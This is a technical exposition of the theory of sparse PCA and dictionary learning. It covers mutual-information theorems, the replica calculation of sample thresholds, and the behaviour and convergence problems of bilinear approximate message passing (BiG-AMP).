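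Lesieur and colleagues also considered signals with r components, where each position is either zero in all components or non-zero in all of them. When r is large, the best estimator does as well as if it knew the non-zero positions, because the r numbers at each position provide evidence about whether it is non-zero. AMP still needs Δ < ρ², so the hard phase extends from Δ = ρ² to Δ = ρ, or from 0.01 to 0.1 in the example with ρ = 0.1. Dictionary learning lacks this shared evidence because each atom has its own pattern of activity.

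### What has been proved

In 2014, Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari proved an early optimality result for sparse PCA with a signal whose entries are 0 or 1. They showed that when the density of ones is high enough, state evolution describes AMP exactly in the limit and no estimator has a lower error than AMP. The entries of this signal have a positive mean, so AMP starts with some overlap with the signal and always does better than guessing. Lesieur and colleagues calculated that AMP is optimal at every noise level for densities above 0.041. Below that density, a hard phase appears in a range the proof did not cover.

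The general theorem is a formula for the mutual information between x and Y. Write i(s) for the information that √s X plus standard Gaussian noise carries about X. For entries of variance 1, the information per entry of x tends to the minimum over q ≥ 0 of

i(λq) + (λ/4)(1 − q)².

The derivative of i(s) is half of mmse(s), so the stationary points of this expression are again the fixed points of state evolution. If q* is the minimiser, the smallest possible error is 1 − q*² for all but countably many λ.

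Physicists had conjectured the formula, and Jean Barbier and co-authors proved it for discrete distributions, provided the expression has at most three stationary points. They analysed AMP on a version of the problem divided into coupled blocks, similar to the block matrices that help AMP in compressed sensing. Lelarge and Miolane then proved the formula without AMP, for every distribution with finite variance and any fixed number of components. For distributions with bounded values, they also proved that the squared overlap between a random sample from the posterior and the true x converges to q*².

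Miolane (2017), in *Fundamental limits of low-rank matrix estimation*, extended the result to two different factors, which is the form that dictionary learning with a fixed number of atoms takes. For one atom there are two overlaps, q_u for the atom and q_v for its coefficients, and they satisfy

q_u = 1 − mmse_u(λ(P/M)q_v)

q_v = 1 − mmse_v(λq_u).

The ratio P/M appears only in the first equation because all P samples provide evidence about each entry of the atom, while the M entries of a sample provide evidence about that sample's coefficient. When these equations have several solutions, the theorem identifies which one gives the optimal error. Miolane's 2018 notes also give separate errors for the atom and the coefficients.

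### The proof by interpolation

The upper bound on the information comes from a method that Francesco Guerra developed for spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets. It connects the matrix problem to an easy one, in which the statistician receives a separate noisy copy √(λq) xᵢ + noise of each entry. At an intermediate time t between 0 and 1, the data consist of the matrix with signal-to-noise ratio tλ and the separate copies with ratio (1 − t)λq. The information per entry then changes at the rate

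(λ/4)[(1 − q)² − 𝔼(R − q)²],

where R is the overlap between a posterior sample and the true x. This simple form depends on Bayes' rule: when the assumed distributions are correct, the true x behaves statistically like one more sample from the posterior. At t = 0 the information is i(λq). Since the square that is subtracted cannot be negative, the information at t = 1 is at most i(λq) + (λ/4)(1 − q)². This holds for every q, and therefore for the best one.

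To show that the bound is exact, Lelarge and Miolane reveal a small random fraction of the entries of x. This barely changes the total information but makes R concentrate around its mean. They then compare a problem of n + 1 entries with one of n entries. The data about the added entry are equivalent to a single noisy copy of it with signal-to-noise ratio λR, so the added information equals the expression in the formula at q = R. This value is at least the expression's minimum over q, which gives the matching lower bound.

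### Wrong models and sparse noise

These proofs assume that the statistician knows the true distributions and uses the posterior mean. In *Pseudo-Maximum Likelihood Theory for High-Dimensional Rank One Inference*, Grant, Jagannath and Ko (2025) studied estimators that instead maximise a likelihood that may be wrong. They proved that, for a given signal and set of allowed estimates, four averages over pure noise determine the accuracy. Three of these are the variance of the slope of the assumed log-likelihood, the correlation of this slope with the true one, and the average curvature. These three coincide when the model is correct.

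The fourth average is the mean of the slope, which should be zero. If it isn't, estimation can fail completely. For example, if the noise has a positive mean but the statistician assumes it is zero, the largest term in the likelihood is greatest for vectors whose entries have a large average, whatever the true signal is. Grant and colleagues give a correction that can be computed from the data. Even without this problem, the theory is more complicated than in the Bayes-optimal case, because a single overlap no longer describes the solution and the formula involves optimising over a whole function. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking.

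*Computational Thresholds in Multi-Modal Learning via the Spiked Matrix-Tensor Model* (Tabanelli, Mergny and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which minimising a loss does worse than Bayesian AMP on the same data. The data are a noisy matrix and a noisy three-way array that share one factor. Minimising a joint loss over both made the matrix harder to recover than it was alone. Fitting the matrix first and using the result as the starting point for fitting the array restored the thresholds of Bayesian AMP.

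Dumitriu, Flynn and Wang (2026), in *Distinguishability and Recovery for a Doubly Sparse Spiked Wigner Model*, allow both the signal and the noise to be mostly zero. They had previously proved a BBP transition for this model when the number of non-zero signal entries grows with n and each row of the noise has many more than log n non-zero entries. Their new methods can succeed below the spectral threshold. At a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, a sparser signal has larger non-zero entries. If fewer than about √n entries of the signal vector x are non-zero and the noise is dense, single entries of the signal matrix become comparable to the noise, and thresholding can find them. For less sparse signals, a search that takes more computing time can still succeed.

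Another of their methods needs no assumption about the size of the noise. Sparse noise leaves some signal entries unchanged. If the signal takes only a few values, the same number then appears repeatedly in the data, whereas values drawn from a continuous noise distribution almost never repeat.

### From a few atoms to many

With r atoms, the overlap is an r by r matrix whose entries measure how closely each estimated atom resembles each true one. The proofs still work when r is fixed. *The Geometry of Community Detection via the MMSE Matrix* (2019) states the theorem of Lelarge and Miolane as a minimum over a single r by r matrix. But in dictionary learning, the number of atoms N grows in proportion to the dimensions. One of the synthetic experiments of Choi and colleagues has 3,072 atoms, so its overlap matrix would have 9.4 million entries.

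By a rough count, each entry of the overlap matrix fluctuates by about 1/√n, so the squared fluctuations of all r² entries add up to about r²/n. Their contribution per unknown number in the interpolation proof is of order r/n, which vanishes when r is fixed. When r grows in proportion to n, the contribution does not vanish, and the proof breaks down because the fluctuations can change the answer. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024) add in *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance* that the BBP picture also fails, because with so many factors a signal of any strength deforms the whole bulk of eigenvalues.

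## The replica calculation of how many samples are needed

In 2013, two groups of physicists used the replica method, which is not rigorous, to get around the growing overlap matrix. One group was Sakata and Kabashima, and the other was Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2013), in *Phase Diagram and Approximate Message Passing for Blind Calibration and Dictionary Learning*. Working independently, both groups replaced the overlap matrix with one number for the dictionary and one for the codes, and found the same threshold. The two groups then worked together to extend the calculation to general distributions and noise (Kabashima and colleagues).

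### From one posterior to n copies

The calculation starts from the normalising constant of the posterior, which physicists call the partition function:

Z(Y) = ∫ P(F) P(X) P(Y | FX) dF dX.

It adds up the weights of all candidate pairs of F and X. It is also the probability density of the data Y. The free entropy is its average logarithm,

φ = (1/N²) 𝔼[ln Z(Y)],

where the average runs over data sets from the planted model. The factor 1/N² keeps φ finite, because the data contain MP = αγN² numbers.

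Averaging the logarithm directly is intractable. Averaging Z and then taking the logarithm would be easier, but rare data sets with an unusually large Z would dominate the result. The replica method uses the identity

𝔼[ln Z] = lim (1/n) ln 𝔼[Zⁿ] as n → 0.

If n is a whole number, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies of the unknowns, called replicas, that must all explain the same data. One computes 𝔼[Zⁿ] for whole numbers n, looks for a formula that also makes sense for other values of n, and lets n go to zero. A formula that is correct at 1, 2, 3 and so on may still be wrong near zero. The calculation also takes N to infinity before n goes to zero, which is the wrong order. It assumes, too, that ln Z/N² is nearly the same for almost all large data sets.

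Since Z(Y) is itself the density of the data,

𝔼[Zⁿ] = ∫ Z(Y)ⁿ⁺¹ dY.

The true dictionary and codes have become one more replica, number 0, on the same footing as the others.

### Two overlaps

Replica a predicts the value zᵃ = Σᵢ Fᵃ_μi Xᵃ_il for entry (μ, l) of the data. After the integral over Y, the weight of a set of replicas depends on how well their predictions agree. Each prediction is a sum of N terms, so the calculation treats the n + 1 predictions for an entry as jointly Gaussian. It also treats different entries as independent, an approximation that neglects relevant correlations, as Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising*, showed. Only the covariances then matter, and the covariance between the predictions of replicas a and b is the product of two overlaps:

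q_D^ab = (1/M) Σ Fᵃ_μi Fᵇ_μi

q_X^ab = (1/NP) Σ Xᵃ_il Xᵇ_il

The sums run over all entries. For dictionaries, q_D is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For codes, q_X ranges from 0 to ρ, which is the mean square of a coefficient when the non-zero coefficients have unit variance.

These definitions compare atom 17 in one replica with atom 17 in the other. Two replicas with the same atoms in a different order would have an overlap near zero, so both groups have to fix the order or give the estimator a little information about it. One could instead measure error in a way that ignores the order, but Semerjian (2025), in *Some observations on the ambivalent role of symmetries in Bayesian inference problems*, points out that the posterior mean may then no longer be the best estimator, and the optimum loses its simple formula. Semerjian suspects that physicists have underestimated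 this difficulty in matrix factorisation, where the number of equivalent orderings grows with the size of the problem.

With the overlaps fixed, 𝔼[Zⁿ] becomes an integral of

exp(N²[αγA + αB + γC]).

A measures how well replicas with these overlaps agree on the data, while B and C measure how many dictionaries and codes have these overlaps. Because N² is so large, the integral depends only on the point where the expression in brackets is stationary (the saddle-point method).

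### The Nishimori identities

Each pair of replicas still has its own overlap, and the replica-symmetric assumption is that these overlaps are all equal. If the estimator's assumed distributions may be wrong, the truth has to be treated separately from the replicas, and each of the two matrices has three unknowns: the mean square Q of a replica's entries, the overlap q between two replicas, and the overlap m between a replica and the truth. The saddle-point method adds a partner variable for each unknown, making twelve in total.

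When the assumed distributions are correct, the Nishimori identities, named after the physicist Hidetoshi Nishimori, remove most of them. Suppose someone draws F⁰ and X⁰, generates Y from them, and then draws another pair F and X from the posterior given Y. Bayes' rule says that

P(F⁰) P(X⁰) P(Y | F⁰X⁰) = Z(Y) P(F⁰, X⁰ | Y).

The right-hand side describes a different procedure with the same result: draw Y first, then draw F⁰ and X⁰ from the posterior. Given Y, the true pair is therefore a posterior sample like any other. Someone who saw the data and both pairs could not tell which pair was the true one. It follows that for any function A of two pairs,

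𝔼[A(sample, truth)] = 𝔼[A(sample, another sample)].

If A is the overlap, this gives m = q. If A is the mean square of the first pair's entries, it gives Q = 1 for the dictionary, on the scale used for q_D, and Q = ρ for the codes. The partner variables of the two Qs are zero, which leaves q_D, q_X and their two partners. These partners are explicit functions of q_D and q_X.

The identities also let us calculate errors from overlaps. The posterior mean of the codes has mean squared error ρ − 2m_X + q_X, which simplifies to ρ − q_X because m_X = q_X. For the dictionary, Kabashima and colleagues use 1 − q_D as the error. Sakata and Kabashima rescale each estimated atom to full length, so their error is 2 − 2√q_D, and the cosine similarity between an estimated atom and the true one is √q_D. In principle, one could measure these errors without knowing the true codes or dictionary by comparing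 two posterior samples.

Kabashima and colleagues justify replica symmetry with the same identities. In a large system, they expect the overlap between a posterior sample and the truth to concentrate on a single value. The overlap between two samples has the same distribution, so it must concentrate too. If the assumed distributions are wrong, this argument fails, and replica symmetry can break.

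### The equations

Each entry of Y has variance Δ + ρ. Let

V = Δ + ρ − q_D q_X

be the variance that remains after the estimator has made its best prediction of the entry. The data determine a single dictionary entry with signal-to-noise ratio s_D and a single coefficient with signal-to-noise ratio s_X:

s_D = γq_X/V and s_X = αq_D/V.

These are the two partner variables. The ratio s_D is proportional to γ because a dictionary entry affects all P samples, and to q_X because a sample helps only as far as the estimator knows its code. In the same way, a coefficient affects M measurements, which help only as far as the estimator knows the atom. After n has gone to zero, the overlaps satisfy

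q_D = s_D/(1 + s_D)

q_X = ρ − mmse(s_X),

where mmse(s) is the same function as for the spiked model, now for a Gauss-Bernoulli coefficient X.

Setting q_D = 1 in the last equation gives the noise variance 1/s_X = (Δ + ρ − q_X)/α, which is the state evolution of AMP for a known dictionary. An imperfect dictionary raises this noise by increasing V and by reducing the factor q_D in s_X. The equations are the same whether atoms have a fixed length, as in Sakata and Kabashima, or independent Gaussian entries, as in Kabashima and colleagues, because the length of a long Gaussian vector hardly varies.

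If several pairs of overlaps solve the equations, the free entropy decides between them. With i(s) again for the mutual information between X and its noisy copy, it is

φ = −(αγ/2) ln(2πeV) + (α/2)[s_D(1 − q_D) − ln(1 + s_D)] + γ[s_X(ρ − q_X)/2 − i(s_X)].

The first term is larger when the overlaps leave less of the data unexplained. The terms with ln(1 + s_D) and i(s_X) subtract a penalty for specifying the dictionary and the codes that precisely. Setting the derivatives of φ to zero gives the equations above. Kabashima and colleagues print the explicit dictionary-learning formula with the opposite overall sign, so the correct solution in their version is the one with the smallest value.

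Kabashima and colleagues also derived the equations by the cavity method, which tracks the messages in an algorithm instead of using replicas. The two derivations agree, which makes algebraic mistakes less likely. But both methods rely on the same assumption about correlations, so their agreement does not test that assumption.

### Success, failure and a solution in between

Without noise, Sakata and Kabashima found three kinds of solution.

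In the success solution, q_D = 1 and q_X = ρ, so the estimator recovers the dictionary and all the codes exactly.

In the failure solution, both overlaps are zero. The estimated atoms are unrelated to the true ones, and the best guess for every coefficient is zero. This always solves the equations, because learning anything about the individual atoms from the samples requires some knowledge of the codes, and vice versa.

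The middle solution has overlaps between these extremes. For α = 0.5, ρ = 0.2 and three samples per atom, solving the equations numerically gives q_D ≈ 0.65 and q_X ≈ 0.09. The estimated atoms would have a cosine similarity of about 0.81 with the true ones, but the error in the codes would be more than half the error from guessing zero. For the same α and ρ, the middle solution disappears at γ ≈ 3.84, where message passing should start to succeed.

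### Why success begins at the counting bound

The success solution exists only if small errors stay small. Suppose there is a little noise and both overlaps are close to their maximum. From the equation for q_D, the dictionary error is

1 − q_D ≈ 1/s_D ≈ V/(γρ).

At high signal-to-noise ratio the estimator knows which coefficients are active, so only the ρN active ones contribute to the error in the codes:

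ρ − q_X ≈ ρ/s_X ≈ ρV/α.

To leading order, V is Δ plus ρ times the dictionary error plus the error in the codes. Substituting gives

V = Δ + V/γ + ρV/α, or V = Δ/(1 − 1/γ − ρ/α).

V is a variance and has to be positive, so the solution requires

1/γ + ρ/α < 1, or γ > α/(α − ρ).

This is the counting bound.

Of the MP numbers in the data, a share 1/γ is needed to determine the MN entries of the dictionary, and a share ρ/α is needed to determine the ρNP active coefficients. The rest averages out the noise. For α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the active coefficients need 40 per cent of the data. That leaves 60 per cent for the dictionary, so γ must exceed 1/0.6 ≈ 1.667. At γ = 2, the dictionary needs 50 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent to average out the noise, and V is ten times the noise variance when the noise is weak.

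The same sum determines stability, because without noise each iteration of the equations multiplies a small V by 1/γ + ρ/α. This factor is 0.9 at γ = 2, so the errors shrink to zero, but it is 1.07 at γ = 1.5, so they grow even if the iteration starts close to the truth.

Existence alone would not make success the Bayes-optimal solution, since the failure or middle solution could still have a higher free entropy. When V is small, however, the logarithms in φ dominate, and for the success solution they add up to

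φ ≈ (g/2) ln(1/Δ), with g = (α − ρ)γ − α.

As the noise goes to zero, this free entropy grows without bound whenever g is positive, which is again the condition γ > α/(α − ρ). The free entropies of the other solutions stay finite. The failure solution, for example, has φ = −(αγ/2) ln(2πe(Δ + ρ)), the value for data made of independent Gaussian numbers. So whenever the success solution exists, it has practically all of the posterior weight.

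Multiplying g by N² gives MP − MN − ρNP, the number of known numbers minus the number of unknown ones, which explains the divergence. Near the truth, each data entry contributes a factor of about 1/√Δ to the posterior weight, because that is roughly the predicted density of the observed value. Each unknown number contributes a factor of about √Δ, because only values within roughly that distance of the true one fit the data. With 500 dimensions, 1,000 atoms, 200 of them active on average, and 2,000 samples, there are 1,000,000 known and 900,000 unknown numbers. Cutting the noise variance by a factor of 100 multiplies the weight of the solutions near the truth by 10 to the power 100,000. The positions of the active coefficients subtract only a finite term, which Sakata and Kabashima find to be γ times the entropy of a variable that is 1 with probability ρ.

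For 1,000 atoms, the predicted threshold is therefore 1,667 samples. In this example, failure is the only stable solution below the threshold, so the optimal error drops at the threshold from that of pure guessing to zero. Whenever α exceeds ρ, a number of samples proportional to N is enough, and the constant of proportionality is the smallest that a counting argument allows.

Partial knowledge of the dictionary doesn't lower this threshold. Krzakala and colleagues also studied blind calibration, in which the estimator starts with a noisy copy of the dictionary. For noiseless samples, the threshold is α/(α − ρ) however accurate the copy is, unless it is exact. The data must still determine MN real numbers exactly, and knowing each to within one per cent doesn't change how many there are. The problem becomes recovery with a known dictionary, where α > ρ is enough, only when the error in the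 copy is much smaller than the noise in the samples.

The estimator also doesn't need the exact density of the codes for a perfect solution to exist. When Sakata and Kabashima set the assumed density to 0.8 or 1.5 times the true density, the error was higher where recovery was imperfect, but the zero-error solution remained.

With a little noise, the optimal error still jumps, but to a value of order Δ instead of zero. The jump disappears with more noise. For α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, Kabashima and colleagues found that the error already changes smoothly at Δ = 0.01, which is 5 per cent of the signal's variance.

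### Earlier bounds on the number of samples

The combinatorial count that Sakata and Kabashima cite comes from a 2006 theorem by Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives the theorem's conditions, which require every possible set of k atoms to be the exact set of active atoms in at least k + 1 samples. Samples that share a set lie in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by its atoms, and k + 1 of them are enough to show that they share it. The intersections of these subspaces then determine the atoms. With 10 atoms and k = 2 there are 45 pairs, so the count is 3 × 45 = 135 samples. The counting bound gives at most a few dozen if M is well above k.

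The combinatorial theorem guarantees that no other dictionary of the allowed kind fits the data. The original version placed conditions on the rival dictionary and its codes as well as on the true ones, and Hillar and Sommer removed the conditions on the rival. They also constructed a fixed set of codes that works for every dictionary in which different k-sparse codes always give different samples. The number of samples this requires is k times the square of the number of possible sets of active atoms, or 4,050 in the small example. The replica calculation instead concerns typical random dictionaries and codes. It requires far fewer samples because each one constrains all of its active atoms at once, even if the same set never occurs again.

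Sakata and Kabashima also cite Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, for the claim that a number of samples of order NM is enough to learn almost all dictionaries. With 500 dimensions and 1,000 atoms, NM is 500,000. But the theorem in that paper bounds how much worse a learned dictionary represents new samples than the samples it was trained on. A dictionary with the wrong atoms can represent both about equally well, so the theorem does not bound the number of samples needed to recover the right atoms, and we can learn little from comparing 500,000 with 1,667.

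Other results come closer to a linear number of samples, but for dictionaries that are not overcomplete. Gribonval and Schnass (2009) proved in *Dictionary Identification* that, for random sparse codes and a basis whose atoms overlap little enough, about N log N samples typically make the true factorisation a local minimum of an L1 criterion. An algorithm could still end in a different minimum. Cohen and Gillis (2018) removed the logarithm for complete dictionaries in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*. They showed that order N samples can guarantee a unique factorisation if a fixed proportion of the coefficients is zero, even only 10 per cent. This supports the linear growth that the replica method predicts, but the theorem does not cover overcomplete dictionaries or determine the constant. An earlier replica study by Sakata and Kabashima had found linear growth for overcomplete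 dictionaries too, but it analysed a least-squares fit with a limit on the number of non-zero coefficients, which needs a larger α than the Bayes-optimal estimator.

### Where failure stops being stable

Beyond γ = 1.667 the success solution has nearly all the posterior weight, but this does not remove the failure solution. To see how long it survives, start with tiny overlaps. V is then about Δ + ρ, and the equations reduce to

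q_D ≈ γq_X/(Δ + ρ)

q_X ≈ αρ²q_D/(Δ + ρ).

Going once through both equations multiplies q_D by αγρ²/(Δ + ρ)². If this factor is below 1, any small overlap shrinks back to zero. The failure solution is therefore locally stable as long as

γ < (Δ + ρ)²/(αρ²),

which without noise is simply γ < 1/α.

For α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the limit is 2.0, so with 1,000 atoms failure stays stable up to 2,000 samples, although 1,667 are enough in principle. At 1,800 samples, an accidental overlap with the true dictionary shrinks by 10 per cent in each round. Noise widens the range, raising the limit to about 2.2 at Δ = 0.01. Just above the limit, the overlap starts to grow continuously from zero, and the stable middle solution begins there in this example.

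The limit coincides with the BBP transition for a single atom. If we treat one atom as the signal and the other N − 1 as independent noise, the total noise in each entry of Y has variance of about Δ + ρ, and the atom's signal-to-noise ratio, in the spiked model's convention, is λ = αρ/(Δ + ρ). PCA finds a single spike when λ²P/M exceeds 1, and inserting λ gives exactly the condition under which failure becomes unstable. PCA on the actual data would not find the atom, because the other atoms are just as strong and produce their own structure.

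The noiseless limit 1/α does not depend on the density ρ of the codes, so sparser codes lower the information-theoretic threshold without making failure less stable. As ρ goes to zero at α = 0.5, the threshold falls to one sample per atom while the limit stays at two. The gap is wider for more overcomplete dictionaries. In the largest synthetic setting of Choi and colleagues, 1/α is 16 samples per atom, or 196,608 samples in total. This is about 15 times the counting bound but well below the million samples they used.

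For dense codes the order reverses. The two values are equal at ρ = α(1 − α), which is 0.25 for α = 0.5. At ρ = 0.3, failure becomes unstable at two samples per atom, but exact recovery requires 2.5. Between 2 and 2.5 samples per atom, the estimator can learn something about the atoms, but no method can recover them exactly.

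## Message passing when both matrices are unknown

The overlap equations of the replica calculation also predict the behaviour of a version of AMP that estimates the dictionary and the codes at the same time. Parker, Schniter and Cevher (2013) developed a practical form of it, BiG-AMP, in *Bilinear Generalized Approximate Message Passing*. The problem is bilinear because FX is linear in either matrix when the other is fixed. Krzakala and colleagues published a closely related algorithm in 2013, and Kabashima and colleagues later used it to calculate how many samples an efficient method should need.

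### From messages to matrix products

Both algorithms approximate belief propagation, a method for computing posterior probabilities on a graph. The graph has one node for every entry of Y and one for every unknown dictionary entry and coefficient. The data entry in row μ and column l depends on N dictionary entries and N coefficients, so its node has 2N connections. For each connection, the method computes a message, which is a probability distribution for the unknown based on all the data except the entry at the other end. The messages give exact posterior probabilities on a graph without loops. The graph for dictionary learning has many loops, but Kabashima and colleagues conjecture that the method is still exact for very large random matrices, where each connection is weak.

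With 500 dimensions, 1,000 atoms and 4,000 samples, each iteration would need 4 billion messages to the data entries. Two approximations reduce the work. First, a predicted data entry is a sum of N small terms, so its distribution is nearly Gaussian and the messages need only carry means and variances. Second, the messages about one unknown differ only slightly from one data entry to the next, so a single mean and variance per unknown can replace them, as long as the algorithm corrects for the small differences. This leaves 9 million numbers.

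To find the correction, let F̂_μi and x̂_il be the current estimates, with variances e_μi and c_il, and let g_μl measure how far the data entry y_μl lies from its predicted value. Without that entry, the two estimates would be about

F̂_μi − e_μi x̂_il g_μl and x̂_il − c_il F̂_μi g_μl.

Multiplying these and summing over the N atoms gives the product F̂X̂, minus g_μl times the sum of F̂_μi² c_il + e_μi x̂_il². The subtracted term is the memory term of ordinary AMP, but with one part for each unknown matrix.

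If the matrices are large and the assumed distributions are correct, averages can replace the individual variances. One iteration is then

G = (Y − F̂X̂ + bG′)/V

U = X̂ + F̂ᵀG/s_X − [(1 − q_D)/q_D] X̂

H = F̂ + GX̂ᵀ/(N s_D) − [(ρ − q_X)/q_X] F̂

X̂ ← η(U) and F̂ ← [s_D/(1 + s_D)] H.

Here G′ is the previous G, and b = q_D(ρ − q_X) + q_X(1 − q_D). The algorithm computes q_D and q_X as mean squares of its own estimates, which by the Nishimori identities equal the overlaps with the truth. V, s_D and s_X follow from q_D and q_X as in the replica equations.

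The first line computes the output function, which turns the difference between data and prediction into a correction. For Gaussian noise, the output function is the residual divided by its expected variance. Other kinds of data need other output functions, such as zero for a missing entry. BiG-AMP is "generalized" because it allows any known relation between an entry of FX and the corresponding entry of Y.

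The next two lines compute U, which behaves like the true codes plus noise of variance 1/s_X, and H, which behaves like the true dictionary plus noise of variance 1/(N s_D). Apart from the memory term and the scaling, the matrix GX̂ᵀ is the direction in which changing the dictionary reduces the squared error fastest. Gradient descent moves an SAE's decoder in the same direction if the penalty and the codes are held fixed. The last term in each line removes another feedback effect. The data entry y_μl has already influenced the estimate F̂_μi, so multiplying the two would count the entry's evidence twice.

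The algorithm uses a different denoiser for each matrix because the matrices have different distributions. For the codes, the denoiser η is the same posterior mean as when the dictionary is known. The dictionary is Gaussian, so its denoiser multiplies every entry by the same number. When the codes are poorly known, s_D is small and the estimated atoms are short. The atoms grow towards full length as s_D increases.

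With a known dictionary, q_D is 1, the extra correction to U vanishes, and the updates for the codes reduce to ordinary AMP.

### How BiG-AMP differs

BiG-AMP keeps a separate variance for every unknown. Kabashima and colleagues also derive a version that does this, but their formula for the precision of a coefficient (one over its noise variance) has extra terms:

Σ_μ [(F̂_μi² + e_μi)/V_μl − g_μl² e_μi].

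If the model is correct, g_μl² equals 1/V_μl on average, so the terms in e_μi cancel. They may not cancel in a particular run, though. Early on, when the estimated dictionary is close to zero, these terms make up nearly the whole sum, and large residuals make it negative. This gives a negative variance, which is meaningless, and the iteration can break down.

Parker and colleagues leave out the terms in e_μi, which keeps every variance positive. Kabashima and colleagues object that these terms are not small and that dropping them can change the solution the algorithm stops at. The terms cancel when the assumed distributions are correct and the matrices are large, but the objection matters when the assumed distributions are wrong, as they would be for real data.

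The two algorithms also use slightly different time indices. For instance, a product may combine two current estimates in one, and a current and a previous estimate in the other. The difference doesn't change the fixed points, but the derivation of state evolution requires the right indices.

### The predicted number of samples

State evolution for the bilinear algorithm uses the overlap equations as a recursion. The overlaps after one iteration determine V, s_D and s_X, which determine the next overlaps. Kabashima and colleagues, who write m_F and m_X for the two overlaps, start the recursion from a tiny positive q_D because it would stay at zero if it started there. They find that the exact starting value does not affect the outcome. The stable solution the recursion reaches gives AMP's predicted error.

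AMP can learn something only where the failure solution is unstable, that is, if

γ > (Δ + ρ)²/(αρ²) = (1 + Δ/ρ)²/α.

The second form shows that the condition depends on the noise only through Δ/ρ, the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. When the two variances are equal, message passing needs four times as many samples to get started, which at α = 0.5 means eight per atom instead of two.

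AMP can start to learn the dictionary without recovering it exactly. At α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2 without noise, Sakata and Kabashima found that the middle solution lasts until γ = 3.841. For a dictionary of 1,000 atoms, the theory predicts that no method learns anything about the atoms from fewer than 1,667 samples. Between 1,667 and 2,000 samples, the data determine the dictionary exactly, but AMP still learns nothing. Between 2,000 and 3,841 samples, AMP finds atoms that point in roughly the right directions and then stops improving. With more than 3,841 samples, it recovers everything. AMP thus needs 2.3 times as many samples as the best possible estimator for exact recovery.

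The size of this gap depends strongly on the density of the codes. The table gives the noiseless predictions for α = 0.5.

| Density ρ | Active atoms out of 1,000, in 500 dimensions | Samples per atom, best estimator | Samples per atom, AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | very few | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 1.67 | 3.84 |
| approaching 0.317 | 317 | 2.73 | grows without bound |
| 0.317 to 0.5 | 317 to 500 | from 2.73 upwards without bound | no number is enough |

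At high densities, AMP has the same limit as when the dictionary is known. More samples do not raise this limit, because each sample adds its own unknown code. At ten samples per atom, the best estimator could handle densities up to 0.45.

The gap at the sparse end is more surprising, and Kabashima and colleagues call it "striking". AMP needs twice the minimum number of samples even for very sparse codes, which one might expect to be easy. Its threshold of two samples per atom is also 1/α, the point where a small overlap begins to grow. So the difficulty for very sparse codes is in getting started, and once AMP has learned a little about the atoms, it recovers them exactly. At ρ = 0.05, its predicted error falls at the threshold from almost that of pure guessing to zero.

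Sparsity seems to create the hard phase. Kabashima and colleagues applied the same method to low-rank matrix completion, where both factors are dense and only a fraction of the entries of Y are observed. With M = P = 10N and no noise, the equations predict that AMP begins to learn when 10 per cent of the entries are observed and recovers both factors exactly at 20 per cent, which is also the counting bound. The error falls continuously between the two points, and AMP matches the best estimator throughout. When one factor was sparse and the noise was low, they found a jump in the error and a hard phase, though the gap was fairly small for square data matrices with more dimensions than atoms.

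### Noise and partial knowledge of the dictionary

A little noise does not change the shape of the phase diagram. But at Δ = 0.01, with α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the optimal error no longer jumps and the hard phase disappears, so AMP is predicted to match the best estimator for any number of samples.

This happens because noise makes the best estimator worse. At two samples per atom and Δ = 0.01, the weak-noise formula V = 10Δ gives V = 0.1, half the variance of the signal. An error that large violates the assumption behind the formula, so there is no longer a separate accurate solution that AMP fails to find.

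Partial knowledge of the dictionary helps AMP in a different way. In blind calibration, the estimator's noisy copy of the dictionary is

F′ = (F + √η Ξ)/√(1 + η),

where Ξ is a random matrix with the same distribution as F. (This η is a number, unrelated to the denoiser.) The cosine similarity between an atom and its copy is 1/√(1 + η), so η = 0 means a perfect copy, η = 1 a similarity of 0.71, and infinite η no information. In state evolution, the copy adds 1/η to the evidence about each dictionary entry:

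q_D = (1/η + s_D)/(1 + 1/η + s_D).

Zero no longer solves this equation, because the copy always gives some overlap. It also settles the order and signs of the atoms.

An imperfect copy leaves the information-theoretic threshold unchanged but lowers the number of samples AMP needs. For ρ = 0.2, AMP's threshold falls from 3.84 samples per atom towards 1.67 as the copy improves, so the hard phase gradually closes. A copy cannot help with codes denser than 0.317, for which the number of samples AMP needs still diverges.

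For sparse codes, even a very poor copy can affect AMP's performance. At ρ = 0.05, Kabashima and colleagues found an abrupt change in AMP's threshold at η ≈ 68, where the similarity between an atom and its copy is only 0.12. With worse copies, AMP goes from near-total failure to success in one large jump, whereas with better copies its error is already fairly low before a smaller jump takes it to zero.

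### Why the algorithm often fails to converge

All these thresholds are predictions for infinitely large matrices. In practice, the bilinear algorithm often diverges or stops at a poor solution. According to Parker and colleagues, the 2013 algorithm of Krzakala and colleagues did not succeed numerically on dictionary learning. Kabashima and colleagues report that performance depends strongly on implementation details, and that they could not match the theory in all cases at practical sizes.

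The algorithm cannot start from the natural first guess, the prior mean, because it is zero for both matrices. Both products in the updates would then vanish, and the estimates would never change. The algorithm has to start from random estimates instead, so which true atom each estimated atom approaches depends on chance.

A random start, however, violates the Nishimori identities. The estimate has some length but almost no overlap with the truth, whereas the simplified equations require the two to be equal. The general form of state evolution has nine coupled equations, which reduce to the simple recursion only when the identities hold. Kabashima and colleagues found that when they did not impose the identities, state evolution did not always return to a solution that satisfies them, even for infinite matrices. They see this as a main cause of the instability, especially when the algorithm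 updates all unknowns in parallel.

Updating the messages one after another almost removed the problem. But this requires the full set of messages, so it was feasible only for small matrices, where strong finite-size effects influenced the results. The algorithm often got the codes of a very small number of samples wrong. The dictionary update sums contributions from all samples, so these errors spread to the estimated atoms and through them to other codes.

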